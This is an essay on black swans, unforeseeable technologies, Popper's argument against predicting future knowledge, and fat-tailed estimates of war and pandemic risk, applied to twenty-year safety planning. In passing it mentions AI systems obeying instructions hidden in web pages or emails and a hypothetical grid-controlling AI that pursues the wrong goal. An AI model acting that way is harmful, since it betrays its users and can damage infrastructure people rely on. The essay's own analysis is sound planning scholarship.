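# Black swans, unforeseeable technologies and the limits of long-horizon safety planning

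## What black swans, unforeseen technologies and twenty-year safety plans are

A black swan is an event that lies outside what an observer expects, has an extreme impact, and looks predictable only afterwards. The essayist and former derivatives trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb gave the term this meaning in his book *The Black Swan* (2007), and it is now widely used in risk analysis. Black swans are a problem for long-horizon safety plans, which are sets of present commitments meant to reduce serious harm about twenty years ahead. Two decades is long enough for a rare extreme event to occur. Unforeseen technologies can also emerge in that time, including those that planners had not conceived of when they wrote the plan and those whose effects on safety they had not foreseen. People disagree about how much such planning is worth under these conditions. They have debated it for flood defences,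 weapons programmes and pandemic preparation, and more recently for the safety of artificial intelligence, where the early plans are now about twenty years old and can be checked against what happened.

### What makes a swan black

People in the Old World assumed that all swans were white until they found black ones in Australia. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his book, Taleb uses "black swan" to mean an event with three attributes. The event is an outlier, because "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility". It has an extreme impact. After it happens, people come up with explanations that make it seem to have been predictable. Taleb adds in a footnote that the failure of a highly expected event also counts, so an invention that planners rely on but that never arrives can be a black swan, as can one that takes them by surprise.

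Hindsight is a particular problem when studying old plans. Anyone who judges a plan twenty years later knows what happened, and will find early signs of it in the archive that meant little to the people who filed the documents.

Taleb's best-known illustration of a black swan is a turkey. In *The Fourth Quadrant* (2008), the turkey is fed every day for 1,000 days, and each day adds to the statistical evidence that humans care about its welfare. On day 1,001, when that evidence is at its strongest, the butcher kills it. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) describes the same event as a black swan for the turkey but a white swan for the butcher, who planned it, just as the attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the terrorists. Taleb therefore considers an "objective" probability model of black swans impossible. He also thinks such a model would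 miss the point, because whether an event is a surprise depends on who has which information.

In the same way, a new technology often surprises safety planners, such as regulators who had no reason to visit the laboratory, but it rarely surprises the people who spent ten years building it.

A grey swan is a rare, high-impact event whose kind people know in advance but whose timing and size they do not. Taleb himself uses the term for large, infrequent deviations that remain consistent with the statistical properties of the process, and he says that whether an event is a grey swan also depends on the observer. An analyst who works with fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are common enough to dominate totals and averages, may be ready for a crash that a colleague who assumes a bell curve finds unthinkable.

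COVID-19 shows how easily people confuse black, white and grey swans. When commentators began to call the pandemic a black swan, Taleb told Bloomberg that it was a white one and that companies had "no excuse" for being unprepared, as Mothership reported in *Black Swan author Nassim Taleb says Covid-19 pandemic not Black Swan event* (2020). He complained to the New Yorker, in *The Pandemic Isn’t a Black Swan*, that he had not coined the term to provide "a cliché for any bad thing that surprises us". He has a strong case on the first of his criteria. An article in The Conversation noted that the 1918 influenza killed more people than the First World War, and that health experts had published warnings about the next pandemic for years. Others call the pandemic a grey swan, and a November 2025 article in Stuff argues that this label fits because precedents existed and the world was still caught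 off guard. Grey is the more useful word for planning, because a planner in 2006 could have named the hazard but not the year or the death toll.

Taleb's remarks are in some tension. If what counts as a black swan depends on the observer, an airline that had no pandemic in its plans could fairly call this one a black swan. His "no excuse" makes sense only if the test is what the observer could reasonably have found out, and the warnings about pandemics were public. That test is stricter than asking whether the observer was surprised, so planners can be at fault for a failed plan even if the event surprised them.

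### Three ways of being surprised

Terje Aven, a professor of risk management at the University of Stavanger, defines a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to someone's knowledge or beliefs (*Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, 2015). His definition covers three kinds of event: those that nobody knew to be possible, those that other people knew about but the analyst did not, and those that the analyst considered but did not believe would happen, having judged their probability negligible.

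The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), a report to which Aven was a key contributor, illustrates the types of black swan with a man called John, who drinks from a container of water every day until one day the liquid is poisonous. In one type, John never considered the possibility, although plenty of people could have warned him. In another, an analyst listed the poison but judged its probability negligible, on physical grounds that turned out not to apply.

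Such a judgement can appear well supported. Until about 1960, according to the same report, engineers believed that natural gas could not explode in the open air, and they supported this belief with experiments that used too little gas. Later trials with larger volumes showed that all hydrocarbon gases can explode in the open.

A familiar hazard can also surprise people when several failures combine. Every offshore risk analysis includes a blowout, but the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 required several failures: the crew misjudged pressure tests and overlooked fluid entering the well, although it was visible in the logs, the diverter could not divert the gas, and the cutting valve did not seal the well. An analyst who had considered that exact sequence beforehand would probably have dismissed it as too unlikely.

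Aven's definition is broader than some readers of Taleb would allow. Business Insider's *The life of a Thanksgiving turkey* (2015) holds that acknowledging an event is possible disqualifies it as a black swan. Aven's version has a practical advantage, however, because each type of surprise calls for a different remedy. Planners can consult more people to learn what others already know, and they can recheck the assumptions behind a risk judged "negligible". Neither exercise will reveal an event that nobody has thought of. The Norwegian authors give less weight to that last type in their own industry because it has strong knowledge and long experience, which a planner looking twenty years ahead at a young technology lacks.

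Whether an event was foreseeable also depends on how specifically it is described. The Norwegian paper's example of something unknown to the whole scientific community is a new type of virus, which seems to contradict Taleb's description of the pandemic as a white swan. Both can be right, because nobody in 2006 knew of the virus that causes COVID-19, but the idea of a pandemic from some new respiratory virus was thoroughly familiar. Much of the argument over whether the future was foreseeable is about how specific a description a plan requires. Stockpiling masks requires only the general idea of such a pandemic, while stockpiling the right vaccine requires knowing the particular virus.

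### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where one can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where one cannot. Later writers added further distinctions, and an example helps to keep them apart. Suppose that in 2006 a government tells its safety agency to prepare the country for 2026.

The agency must first set a strength standard for offshore platforms. Its engineers cannot predict individual waves, but they have good records and understand the physics, so they can estimate how often a storm will bring waves of a given height. This is risk in Knight's sense. A very high wave may still destroy a platform even if the engineers understood the risk correctly.

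Next is pandemic influenza, which the staff can describe, but they have only a few past cases, from times when medicine and travel were different. They could enter a probability of 0.50, but the agency would still face Knight's uncertainty, because that number would rest on much weaker knowledge than the 0.50 for a coin toss. The Norwegian researchers make the same comparison with a terrorist attack. An analyst might assign 0.50 to both the attack and the coin toss, despite knowing a lot about the coin and very little about the attack. The researchers therefore want analysts to state the strength of their knowledge next to each probability.

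Then someone asks about machines that could do most human work. One adviser extrapolates the growth of computing power. Another denies that computing power is what matters, and a third thinks such machines would be the best thing ever to happen to the country. The agency now faces deep uncertainty, in which people cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Averaging the advisers' estimates would not help much, because they are estimating different things.

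Finally, there are hazards the agency has not thought of. In 2026, a familiar security problem is that an AI system can treat text hidden in a web page or an email as an instruction from its user. The agency's 2006 register of hazards would not have listed this even with a tiny probability, which is how unawareness differs from every kind of uncertainty above. The staff can add a catch-all hypothesis, "something not on my list", but they cannot say how bad that something would be or which precaution would help, so it is hard to compare plans.

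A civilian agency might well have left armed drones out of the same register in 2006, although military writers had already forecast swarms of them in the 1990s. This would have been Aven's second type of surprise, and the agency could have avoided it with a few telephone calls.

Popular labels tend to blur these distinctions. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) trace "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" to engineering circles of the 1950s, before the US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld made the terms famous in 2002. Kay (2020), in *Coronavirus*, places unknown unknowns at the opposite extreme from true randomness, and unawareness belongs at that same extreme. But a World Bank framework described in Econbrowser's *On Known Unknowns and Unknowns Unknowns* (2019) applies the term "black swan" to any shock for which there is no prior about the shape, or even the existence, of a probability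 distribution. The agency's pandemic could then count as a black swan too, and the term would no longer distinguish a hazard that planners cannot quantify from one that they have never imagined.

In *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) propose that some black swans occur in an unchanging environment because people misperceive it, and they object to the habit of blaming black swans on a changing world. They use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action leads with some probability to a new state and brings a reward. Informally, they define this kind of black swan as a combination of state and action that people believe to be impossible although it has a small probability, and whose reward they overestimate. They also argue that the damage from such misperception grows with the number of possible states and the length of the horizon, which would make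 it a greater problem for twenty-year plans than for shorter ones.

Lee and colleagues' leading example is the collapse of Lehman Brothers. They hold that only investors' perception of the bank changed in the final 72 hours. This is debatable, because a bank needs its creditors' confidence and losing that confidence is a change in its environment, but the general proposal does not depend on the example. Their model comes closest to describing Aven's negligible probabilities. Lee and colleagues assume that people work with the true list of states, and they add any state that someone cannot perceive to that list with a probability of zero. An agency cannot do this for a hazard it has never thought of.

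### Why anyone plans twenty years ahead

Many businesses plan for five years and then reassess. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, note that most technology forecasts for business look one to five years ahead. Armed forces often have to look further, because a major defence programme now commonly takes about two decades to get from concept to first operational use, and the underlying research often takes another ten years or more. An army laboratory that chose its research topics in 2006 may have been shaping equipment that soldiers will first use in 2036.

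Large public works and institutions can be just as slow. A tidal barrier needs surveys, money, permits and then construction. An international inspectorate needs a treaty, enough ratifications and trained inspectors. If the protection has to be in place by a certain date, the decision must be made long before then, and delaying it means going without protection when the date arrives. Having to decide early does not enable anyone to predict that far ahead, so Taleb's objection to long-range forecasts still stands. He mocks experts for projecting oil prices thirty years ahead when they cannot predict next summer's price.

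A forecast, unlike a plan, is a claim about what will happen, and people can mark it right or wrong when the date arrives. Kott and Perconti collected statements from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and had to turn them into claims of this kind. Where an author had written that something might be available if research went well, they removed the condition and recorded only that it would be available by 2020.

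A plan sets out what to do now, and one can defend it without believing that the danger will materialise, just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down. In a thought experiment of Taleb's, a legislator gets a law passed that requires locked, bulletproof cockpit doors on every aircraft from September 10, 2001. The law prevents the next day's attacks, but nobody ever learns this, the airlines resent the cost, and the legislator retires thinking that he failed. He needed only to think of such an attack and judge the doors worth their price, without forecasting the date or even thinking an attack likely. The story also shows why safety plans are hard to grade afterwards, since the only visible result of a successful one can be its cost.

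Still, every plan contains some beliefs about the future, even if only that aircraft will continue to have cockpits, and opinions differ on how far planners can rely on them. One view is that future knowledge is unforeseeable in principle, so any plan whose success depends on later discoveries is guesswork. Another is that planners may know what kinds of event to fear but cannot estimate from the record how often extreme cases will occur or how large they will be. A third group, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock calls meliorists, disagrees with both and holds that long-range forecasting works for some subjects and can improve. Kott and Perconti make that claim for military technology. A fourth view is that a good plan does not need a forecast, because planners can look for commitments that do acceptably across many different futures. These views are easier to combine than their advocates'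 tone suggests. Taleb, for example, is scathing about forecasts of extreme events, and he also thinks black swans become much easier to deal with once people concentrate on robustness to error.

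## The argument that future knowledge cannot be foreseen

The most general objection to long-range planning comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that nobody can predict the course of history because nobody can predict what people will discover. By "historicism" he meant the belief that social science can find laws or trends in history and use them to predict how societies will develop. The best-known example is Marx's forecast that capitalism would give way to socialism.

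Popper had worked out the book's main arguments by 1935, according to the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, but at that time he thought he had shown only that historicism was a poor method. The preface adds what he considered a refutation:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
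3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of human history.
4. There can therefore be no theoretical history that predicts social development in the way that theoretical physics predicts physical events.
5. Historicism therefore aims at something impossible.

Popper thought the second step, that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", was decisive and convincing in itself. He added that the argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them. Economists, for example, can still test their theories by predicting what will happen under stated conditions.

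### Why nobody can describe a discovery in advance

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates the second step in *After Virtue* with a conversation in the Old Stone Age. One person predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is, so the first describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and in doing so invents it. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict an invention that depends on a radically new concept, because the prediction would have to contain the concept.

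In Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, a critic objects that Popper has proved only something that is true by definition. If "future knowledge" means things that people will know later but do not know now, then nobody knows them now, but it does not follow that any such knowledge will ever exist. The critic compares Popper to a professor who tells his students that they will get some exam questions wrong because they cannot know the answers to questions whose answers they don't know. The objection to the logic is fair, but it makes little difference to planners, because the critic himself would bet that unforeseen knowledge will shape history, and planners need no more certainty than that.

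Popper also offered a formal proof in *The Open Universe*, which he had mostly written by 1962 and published in 1982. He credited the technique to a personal communication from Alan Turing in about 1950. The proof is meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Suppose a computer has a complete description of itself and must work out what it will print an hour from now. What it prints will depend on everything it does in the meantime, including making this prediction. Unless there is a shortcut, as there is for predicting a clock's reading, the computer can find the answer only by going through the same steps at its usual speed, so the prediction arrives no earlier than the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he concluded from this that no society can scientifically predict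 its own future states of knowledge.

The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing *The Open Universe* for the London Review of Books, thought it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. He had already given up the idea of a fully calculable universe for the simpler reason that no calculator smaller than the universe could hold the necessary information.

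Philosophers still disagree about what proofs of this kind establish. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, describes a computer that knows everything about a deterministic universe and must predict whether a red or a blue bulb will light at noon. At 11:59 it records its answer by pressing a red or a blue button, and a circuit then lights the other bulb, so the computer is always wrong. Rummens and Cuypers argued in 2010 that it fails only because it has to reveal its answer, and that it could have predicted correctly in secret. Gijsbers traces the failure to Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Rummens (2024), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, replies that some cases of the paradox have a different cause. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*,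 thinks the puzzle demonstrates only that nobody can predict something while acting to disprove the prediction.

Planners can largely set this dispute aside, because they do not need to predict future discoveries exactly. A rough idea of which kinds are likely would be useful, and none of these proofs rules that out. The circuit with the two bulbs also resembles a successful safety warning, in which someone predicts a disaster and other people prevent it by acting on the prediction. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, finds the same pattern in Marx, who published an account of capitalism's weaknesses that capitalists could use to prevent a revolution. This was bad for Marx's theory, but a safety plan is meant to prevent the disaster it predicts.

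### Prediction and prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch gives a version of Popper's argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that applies more directly to danger. He calls a claim about the future a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy if it purports to describe what nobody can know yet. Someone who plays Russian roulette can calculate the risk because the number of chambers and the possible outcomes are known. Deutsch argues that nobody can do the same for the future of civilisation, because people have not yet created the knowledge that will shape it. Even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete, so a percentage chance of survival has no sound basis. This problem is unawareness, and collecting more data about the outcomes already listed would not solve it.

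Deutsch also thinks that prophecy is biased towards pessimism, because a prophet can foresee the problems that present trends will cause but not the solutions that people have yet to invent. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and controlling population.

Popper had drawn a similar distinction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A conditional prediction is a claim that one event will follow if another occurs first, while an unconditional prophecy is a claim that the event will happen regardless. Astronomers can make successful unconditional forecasts, such as the dates of eclipses, because, in Popper's view, the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive. This lets them calculate far ahead from physical laws and a description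 of present conditions. Modern society has none of these properties. Forecasters often rely on trends instead, and a trend can stop or reverse when the conditions that produced it change.

Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher, turned this reasoning against longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future should be a moral priority. He cited Popper's preface in *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* (2020) and made the argument central to his 2021 essay *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*. He criticizes, for example, a table of scenarios that multiplies a number of centuries by a number of lives per century to get between 10^14 and 10^45 future lives. Masrani objects that this extends trends without limit, like a parent who sees a child grow from one foot to two feet in a year and expects the child to be fifty feet tall at age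 fifty.

Masrani also has a moral objection. Popper said in an interview that he had once been trapped by the argument that communism was bound to come, so anyone who resisted it shared the blame for the deaths that resistance would cause. Masrani thinks longtermists risk the same mistake when they set aside present suffering because they believe a superintelligence will one day arrive. His warning applies to any plan that treats an outcome as inevitable. It applies much less to a plan to prevent an outcome, because people who make such a plan must believe the outcome can still be avoided.

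Twenty years is also a far shorter horizon than the ones Masrani attacks. He accepts that people can extrapolate trends some way ahead, and he says he does not think all predictions are equally useless. Yet he gives "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities about as broad as a person's) as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction. Popper's argument does not support such a sweeping dismissal. It may give planners a reason to distrust any confident date for AGI, but it gives them no reason to assume AGI is far away.

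### What this means for a plan that reaches to 2046

Suppose a government writes a safety plan in 2026 for the year 2046. The worst danger of 2046 may come from a discovery that nobody can describe today, and the best remedy may come from another. How people respond to the danger will depend on what they have learned in between. The government could spend twenty years preparing for the wrong danger with the wrong tools, and use up money that could have paid for research. Before the discovery of antibiotics, someone trying to prevent deaths from infected wounds could have made sensible hygiene rules, but could not have planned the production of penicillin.

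Popper used this argument against large-scale social planning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, planners are planning partly for future knowledge, which they cannot have now. He preferred what he called piecemeal social engineering, in which a government pursues one specific goal at a time, looks for unintended harm and corrects its course. This is good advice when mistakes show up early and people can repair them, but it is less helpful for a tidal barrier that takes fifteen years to build, or for a disaster that leaves nobody alive to correct the mistake.

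The strength of Popper's argument against a plan depends on how much new knowledge affects the danger. An engineer who sets the height of a sea wall for 2046 has to consider tides, storms and sinking ground. Later discoveries will change these rather little, so the argument is weak against the engineer's plan. It is much stronger against a detailed plan for attacks on computer networks in 2046, because that plan has to account for techniques that attackers and defenders have not invented yet.

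The steps also do not fit together perfectly. McDonough points out that the first step concerns "human knowledge" without specifying what kind, whereas the second concerns scientific knowledge. Much of the knowledge that drives history may be of other kinds, such as a diplomat's sense of what a rival will accept, and a proof about scientific knowledge does not cover these. This gap does little to help planners, who have no obvious way of foreseeing the other kinds of knowledge. The critic in Mises Wire makes the more useful point that even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that nobody can know all the important developments ahead, and some of them may still be knowable.

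### Whether climate policy is a counterexample

Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, replied to Masrani's 2020 essay by pointing to climate change. Governments make climate policy with the year 2100 in mind, and its results will depend on future knowledge of the kind Popper considered unpredictable. Nobody knows how good batteries will become, whether carbon capture will be cheap or how people will adapt to a warmer climate, yet few people conclude that governments should do nothing. Daniel asks why longtermists can't rely on conditional predictions, as climate policy does. He considers the arrival of dangerous AI harder to predict than the climate, but thinks the difference is one of degree.

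Masrani replies that climate forecasts and AI forecasts do differ in kind, because climate science is based on laws and AI forecasts are based on trends. Climate scientists use the greenhouse effect and the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, the thermodynamic principle that warmer air can hold more water vapour. These laws will still hold in 2100. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is a trend despite its name, and it can stop at any time.

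The distinction is sound, but it does not fully answer Daniel. Governments can use physics to estimate roughly how much warming to expect if greenhouse gases reach a given concentration, but not to predict the concentration itself, which depends on inventions, prices and politics. Masrani endorses sceptical remarks about detailed long-range climate models and praises the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for its modest findings. One of these, that temperatures will rise as concentrations increase, is a conditional prediction. Climate policy relies on well-supported conditional predictions, and governments find it worth having despite a great deal of uncertainty about the rest.

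Masrani makes a stronger point when he asks what laws would play this part in forecasts about AI. Nobody can derive the behaviour of future AI systems from a principle as secure as the Clausius–Clapeyron relation, although one can still make conditional claims, for example that a system which controls a power grid and pursues the wrong goal could cause blackouts. Daniel's comparison therefore rebuts the claim that Popper's argument makes such planning impossible, but it does not show that AI plans are equally well supported.

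Michael Aird, another researcher who replied to the 2020 essay, objected to its related claim that the expected value of the future is undefined. He thought this proved too much, because it would rule out every prediction, yet people make many predictions that are better than chance. Aird also noted that longtermists mostly try to influence the far future through events that come much sooner, such as whether a catastrophe wipes out humanity. They can try to prevent extinction without knowing what the survivors' descendants will discover. Likewise, over a shorter horizon, a government that wants to avoid a nuclear war in the 2040s does not need to know what the 2050s will be like.

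### Predicting the class but not the content

MacIntyre's caveman could not predict the wheel without inventing it, but many useful predictions contain much less detail. In an example from Mises Wire, some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television, the sending of moving pictures over a distance, without knowing how to build a television set. Popper's argument rules out knowing the content of a discovery before anyone makes it, but people can still expect a certain kind of discovery.

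A planner in 2006 might have wanted to know whether people would be able to engineer new pathogens by 2026. Scientists had been modifying microbes since the 1970s, and in 2002 a team reported that it had assembled infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. The cost of making DNA was falling, and no known law of nature ruled out further progress. The planner could reasonably have expected that more laboratories would be able to alter pathogens, and more easily, but could not have described CRISPR gene editing, which biologists turned into a general tool in 2012.

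A planner who knew only the class of technology could have justified several precautions. Health agencies could set up surveillance for unfamiliar diseases, and governments could pay for vaccine factories that can switch from one virus to another. Both would also help against natural outbreaks, so the money would not be wasted if genetic engineering stalled. But the planner would have had no grounds for building a detector for the traces of one particular editing method.

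Other precautions look general but depend on particular techniques staying in use. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders and refuse suspicious ones. If laboratories acquire machines to make their own DNA, this screening will miss it. A planner who relies on screening is therefore predicting, perhaps without noticing, that laboratories will keep buying their DNA.

A class can also be too broad to help planners. In a passage that Masrani quotes, Philip Tetlock gives "there will be conflicts" as an example of a ten-year forecast that is obviously true. In 2006, a forecast that attackers would find new ways to take over computers would have been almost as safe. It would have been a good reason to keep critical systems separate from one another, but it would not have led anyone to guard AI systems against instructions hidden in web pages. And if a danger belongs to a class that nobody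 has thought of, planners cannot predict even the class. How often this has happened with important technologies is a historical question, as is the accuracy of long-range forecasts in general.

The argument applies to optimistic forecasts as well as pessimistic ones. Malthus was wrong partly because people found remedies he could not have foreseen, but a contemporary who counted on those remedies would have been guessing. Deutsch believes that people can solve any problem that the laws of nature allow them to solve if they create the right knowledge, but he does not claim that they will create it by a particular date. A government that ignores a danger because it is sure that science will have dealt with it by 2046 is making what he calls a prophecy.

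Popper's argument is a good reason to keep the details of a twenty-year plan open and to distrust any plan that works only if a particular discovery arrives on time. Planning can still be useful, because some precautions work against a whole class of dangers and others depend on facts that new knowledge will hardly change. A planner who has correctly identified a class of danger must still decide how much to spend on it, which depends on how often such events occur and how bad the worst could be.

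## The argument that rare extremes cannot be estimated from the record

Taleb argues that planners cannot decide how much to spend on guarding against wars, pandemics and financial crashes by averaging the harm from past ones, because a few events cause most of the harm, and these are so rare that the record may contain only one of them, or none. Car insurers use such averages every year, and the method works well for them. Taleb's objection is narrower than Popper's because it concerns dangers that planners already know about, and it would hold even if nobody made another discovery.

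### Power-law tails

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset imagines an America in which people's heights have the same average as now, about 1.7 metres, but follow a power law. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. A visitor who measured people in random order would meet long runs of tiny people, and might feel sure of the average until they met a giant.

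In a power law, the probability that an event exceeds size x, for any x above a minimum m, is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

The tail exponent α sets how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. An event twice as large is an eighth as likely if α is 3, and half as likely if α is 1.

The formula also implies that, when α exceeds 1, the worst fraction p of events causes a share p^(1−1/α) of all harm. These events are the ones larger than m·p^(−1/α), and the average size of the events above any threshold is α/(α − 1) times that threshold. The share is p times the average size of the worst events, divided by the average size of all events.

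The largest event is typically larger over a longer period. If each event exceeds size x with probability (m/x)^α, then on average n(m/x)^α of n events will exceed x. This number equals 1 when x is m·n^(1/α), so the typical maximum grows in proportion to n^(1/α).

| Tail exponent α | Share of harm from the worst 1% of events | Growth of the typical largest event over a period 20 times longer |
|---|---|---|
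| 3 | 5% | 2.7 times |
| 1.5 | 22% | 7 times |
| 1.1 | 66% | 15 times |
| 0.65 | no fixed share | 100 times |

Suppose an agency has watched a hazard for one year and is planning for the next twenty. If α is 1.1, it should expect the worst event of those twenty years to be about 15 times as large as the worst it has recorded. If event sizes were distributed like real human heights, the worst event would be barely larger than the one on record.

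### Why the average misleads

At α = 1.1, the worst thousandth of events cause 53% of the harm. About 37% of records that are 1,000 events long will contain none of these events, and their averages will typically be less than half the true figure. A few other records will give averages that are too high because they happen to include an extremely large event. More data helps, but very slowly. The worst 1 in n events account for only a tenth of the harm once n reaches 100 billion, which is more than the number of wars ever fought.

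When α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average. If events are sorted into size ranges, each ten times larger than the one before, then at α = 1.1 each range adds about 79% as much to the average as the previous one, so the sum settles at a finite value. At α = 1 each range adds the same amount, and below 1 each adds more than the last, so the sum grows without limit. A finite record still has an average, but it tends to rise as the record gets longer. At α = 0.65, a record twenty times longer typically has an average about five times higher.

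This is a problem for anyone who wants to choose the plan with the best expected value, the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If every plan has an infinite expected loss, the calculation cannot rank them. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, considers a worse case, in which the possible gains are as extreme as the possible losses. He models a distant future in which isolated settlements multiply or die out and life may turn out good or bad. A simplified version of the resulting distribution, which he calls the Aquila game, has tails equivalent to α = 0.5 in both directions. Its expected value is undefined because it is the sum of an infinite gain and an infinite loss.

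If a prospect includes any chance of the Aquila game, however small, its expected value is undefined too. Wilkinson points out that someone who relies on expected value alone then cannot say that saving a child's life is better than doing nothing, or even that two breakfast cereals with identical effects on the future are equally good. He finds this absurd and considers two ways to avoid it. People could give less weight to extreme outcomes, which makes them sensitive to risk. Or they could cut equal slivers of probability off both ends of the distribution, average what remains, and use the value this average approaches as the slivers shrink to zero. He calls this second method Invariant Value Theory.

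Wilkinson acknowledges that the second repair has drawbacks. It violates a standard axiom of decision theory, that mixing two options with the same third option should not change which of the two is better. It can also imply that a tiny increase in the chance of a good distant future outweighs any finite benefit today.

One of the simpler methods that Wilkinson examines is useful for a twenty-year safety plan, even though such a plan does not need to value the whole future. Relative Expectation Theory compares the worst outcome under one plan with the worst under the other, the median with the median, and so on along both distributions. A plan that saves 1,000 more lives than the other at every point is better, even if the average outcome of either plan is undefined. The method fails when a plan changes the probability of playing something like the Aquila game at all, as a plan to reduce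 the risk of extinction would.

### Two thousand years of war

The record of wars is the best-studied test of whether real dangers have such small exponents. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) assembled 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 casualties. For the 331 conflicts above 25,000 casualties, their estimate is equivalent to an α of about 0.67. When they scaled old casualties up to today's world population, it fell to about 0.63. With either figure, the mean number of casualties per war would be infinite.

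Ancient casualty figures are unreliable. Historians attribute about 13 million deaths to the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, and Cirillo and Taleb think the true number could be ten times smaller. They re-estimated α on 100,000 versions of the data, each with up to a tenth of the large conflicts removed at random, and it stayed below 1 in more than 99% of them. Most of the exceptions were missing very large conflicts such as the world wars. This method protects well against random gaps, but less well against an error that runs through the whole record, such as grouping a century of separate campaigns under one name like "the Mongol invasions".

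Average losses from war cannot really be infinite, because a war cannot kill more people than there are, as Cirillo and Taleb themselves point out. They transformed the data so that a death toll equal to the world's population, then 7.2 billion, became infinity. They then fitted a power law to the transformed figures and converted the result back. For conflicts with more than 145,000 casualties in today's terms, the resulting "shadow mean" was 36.9 million, compared with a plain average of 17.7 million in the record. Raising the ceiling to 9 billion people increased the shadow mean only to 40.4 million. In his section on war for *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo calls the mean "only apparently" infinite and thinks extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, can support prudent forecasts with many caveats.

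The physical bound therefore makes the average finite, but the record is still not a safe guide to it, since the plain average was too low by half. The corrected figure also depends on the power law holding for conflicts that kill more than 19% of the people then alive, and the data contain no such conflict. Taleb and Cirillo do estimate the tail from history, although Taleb's position is sometimes summarised as a claim that nobody can learn anything about extremes from it. They reject averaging past losses and treating the result as the expected loss.

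A planner can use these numbers to estimate tolerably well whether a great war will occur, but only poorly how bad it would be. Conflicts with more than 5 million casualties have started about 93 years apart on average, with very irregular gaps. If they occur at random and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in the next twenty years is about 19%. If one does occur and α is 0.67, the chance that it will exceed 50 million casualties is roughly one in five, and the chance that it will exceed 500 million is nearly 5%. Allowing for two standard errors in either direction, that last figure could be from 2.5% to 7%.

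### How long a peace proves anything

Many people believe that great wars have become less likely since 1945. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested this on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, counting only battle deaths. He found that the larger wars fit a power law. His exponent of 1.53 describes the density of the distribution, so it corresponds to an α of 0.53 in the formula above, a slightly fatter tail than Cirillo and Taleb's.

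Wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. But when Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of war never changed, about 62% of them contained a period at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940. He concluded that the post-war pattern would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant change.

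Peacemaking may still have reduced the risk of large wars. There have been so few that a test of this kind could easily miss a real improvement, and Clauset says only that any change cannot have been dramatic. He also told Nautilus, in *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, that a model with information about who fights whom, where and why might shorten the time needed to detect a change. Alliances, trade and nuclear deterrence may all be reasons to think that the risk has fallen, but we cannot yet confirm this from the count of wars. A plan for 2046 therefore cannot treat eighty years without a world war as proof of safety.

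Clauset estimates a 43% chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War, assuming the risk has stayed constant. That is roughly 11% over any twenty years, and few governments would ignore an 11% risk of any other disaster on that scale.

The timing of wars may contain more information than Clauset's model uses. He found that wars worldwide start at random, as if at a constant rate. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2023) examines the gaps between conflicts within each pair of states from 1816 to 2014 and finds that they follow a power law. Under such a law, the longer two countries have been at peace, the less likely they are to fight in the coming year. A long peace between France and Germany would then be mild evidence that those two countries will stay at peace, but much weaker evidence about the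 world as a whole.

### Pandemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied the same methods to deaths in major epidemics over the past 2,500 years and found an extremely fat tail. They objected to comparing deaths from a new disease with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders because an infection, unlike these accidents, can cause several more infections. A small early count is therefore weak evidence of a small final toll, and a government that assumes otherwise will see every early precaution as an overreaction.

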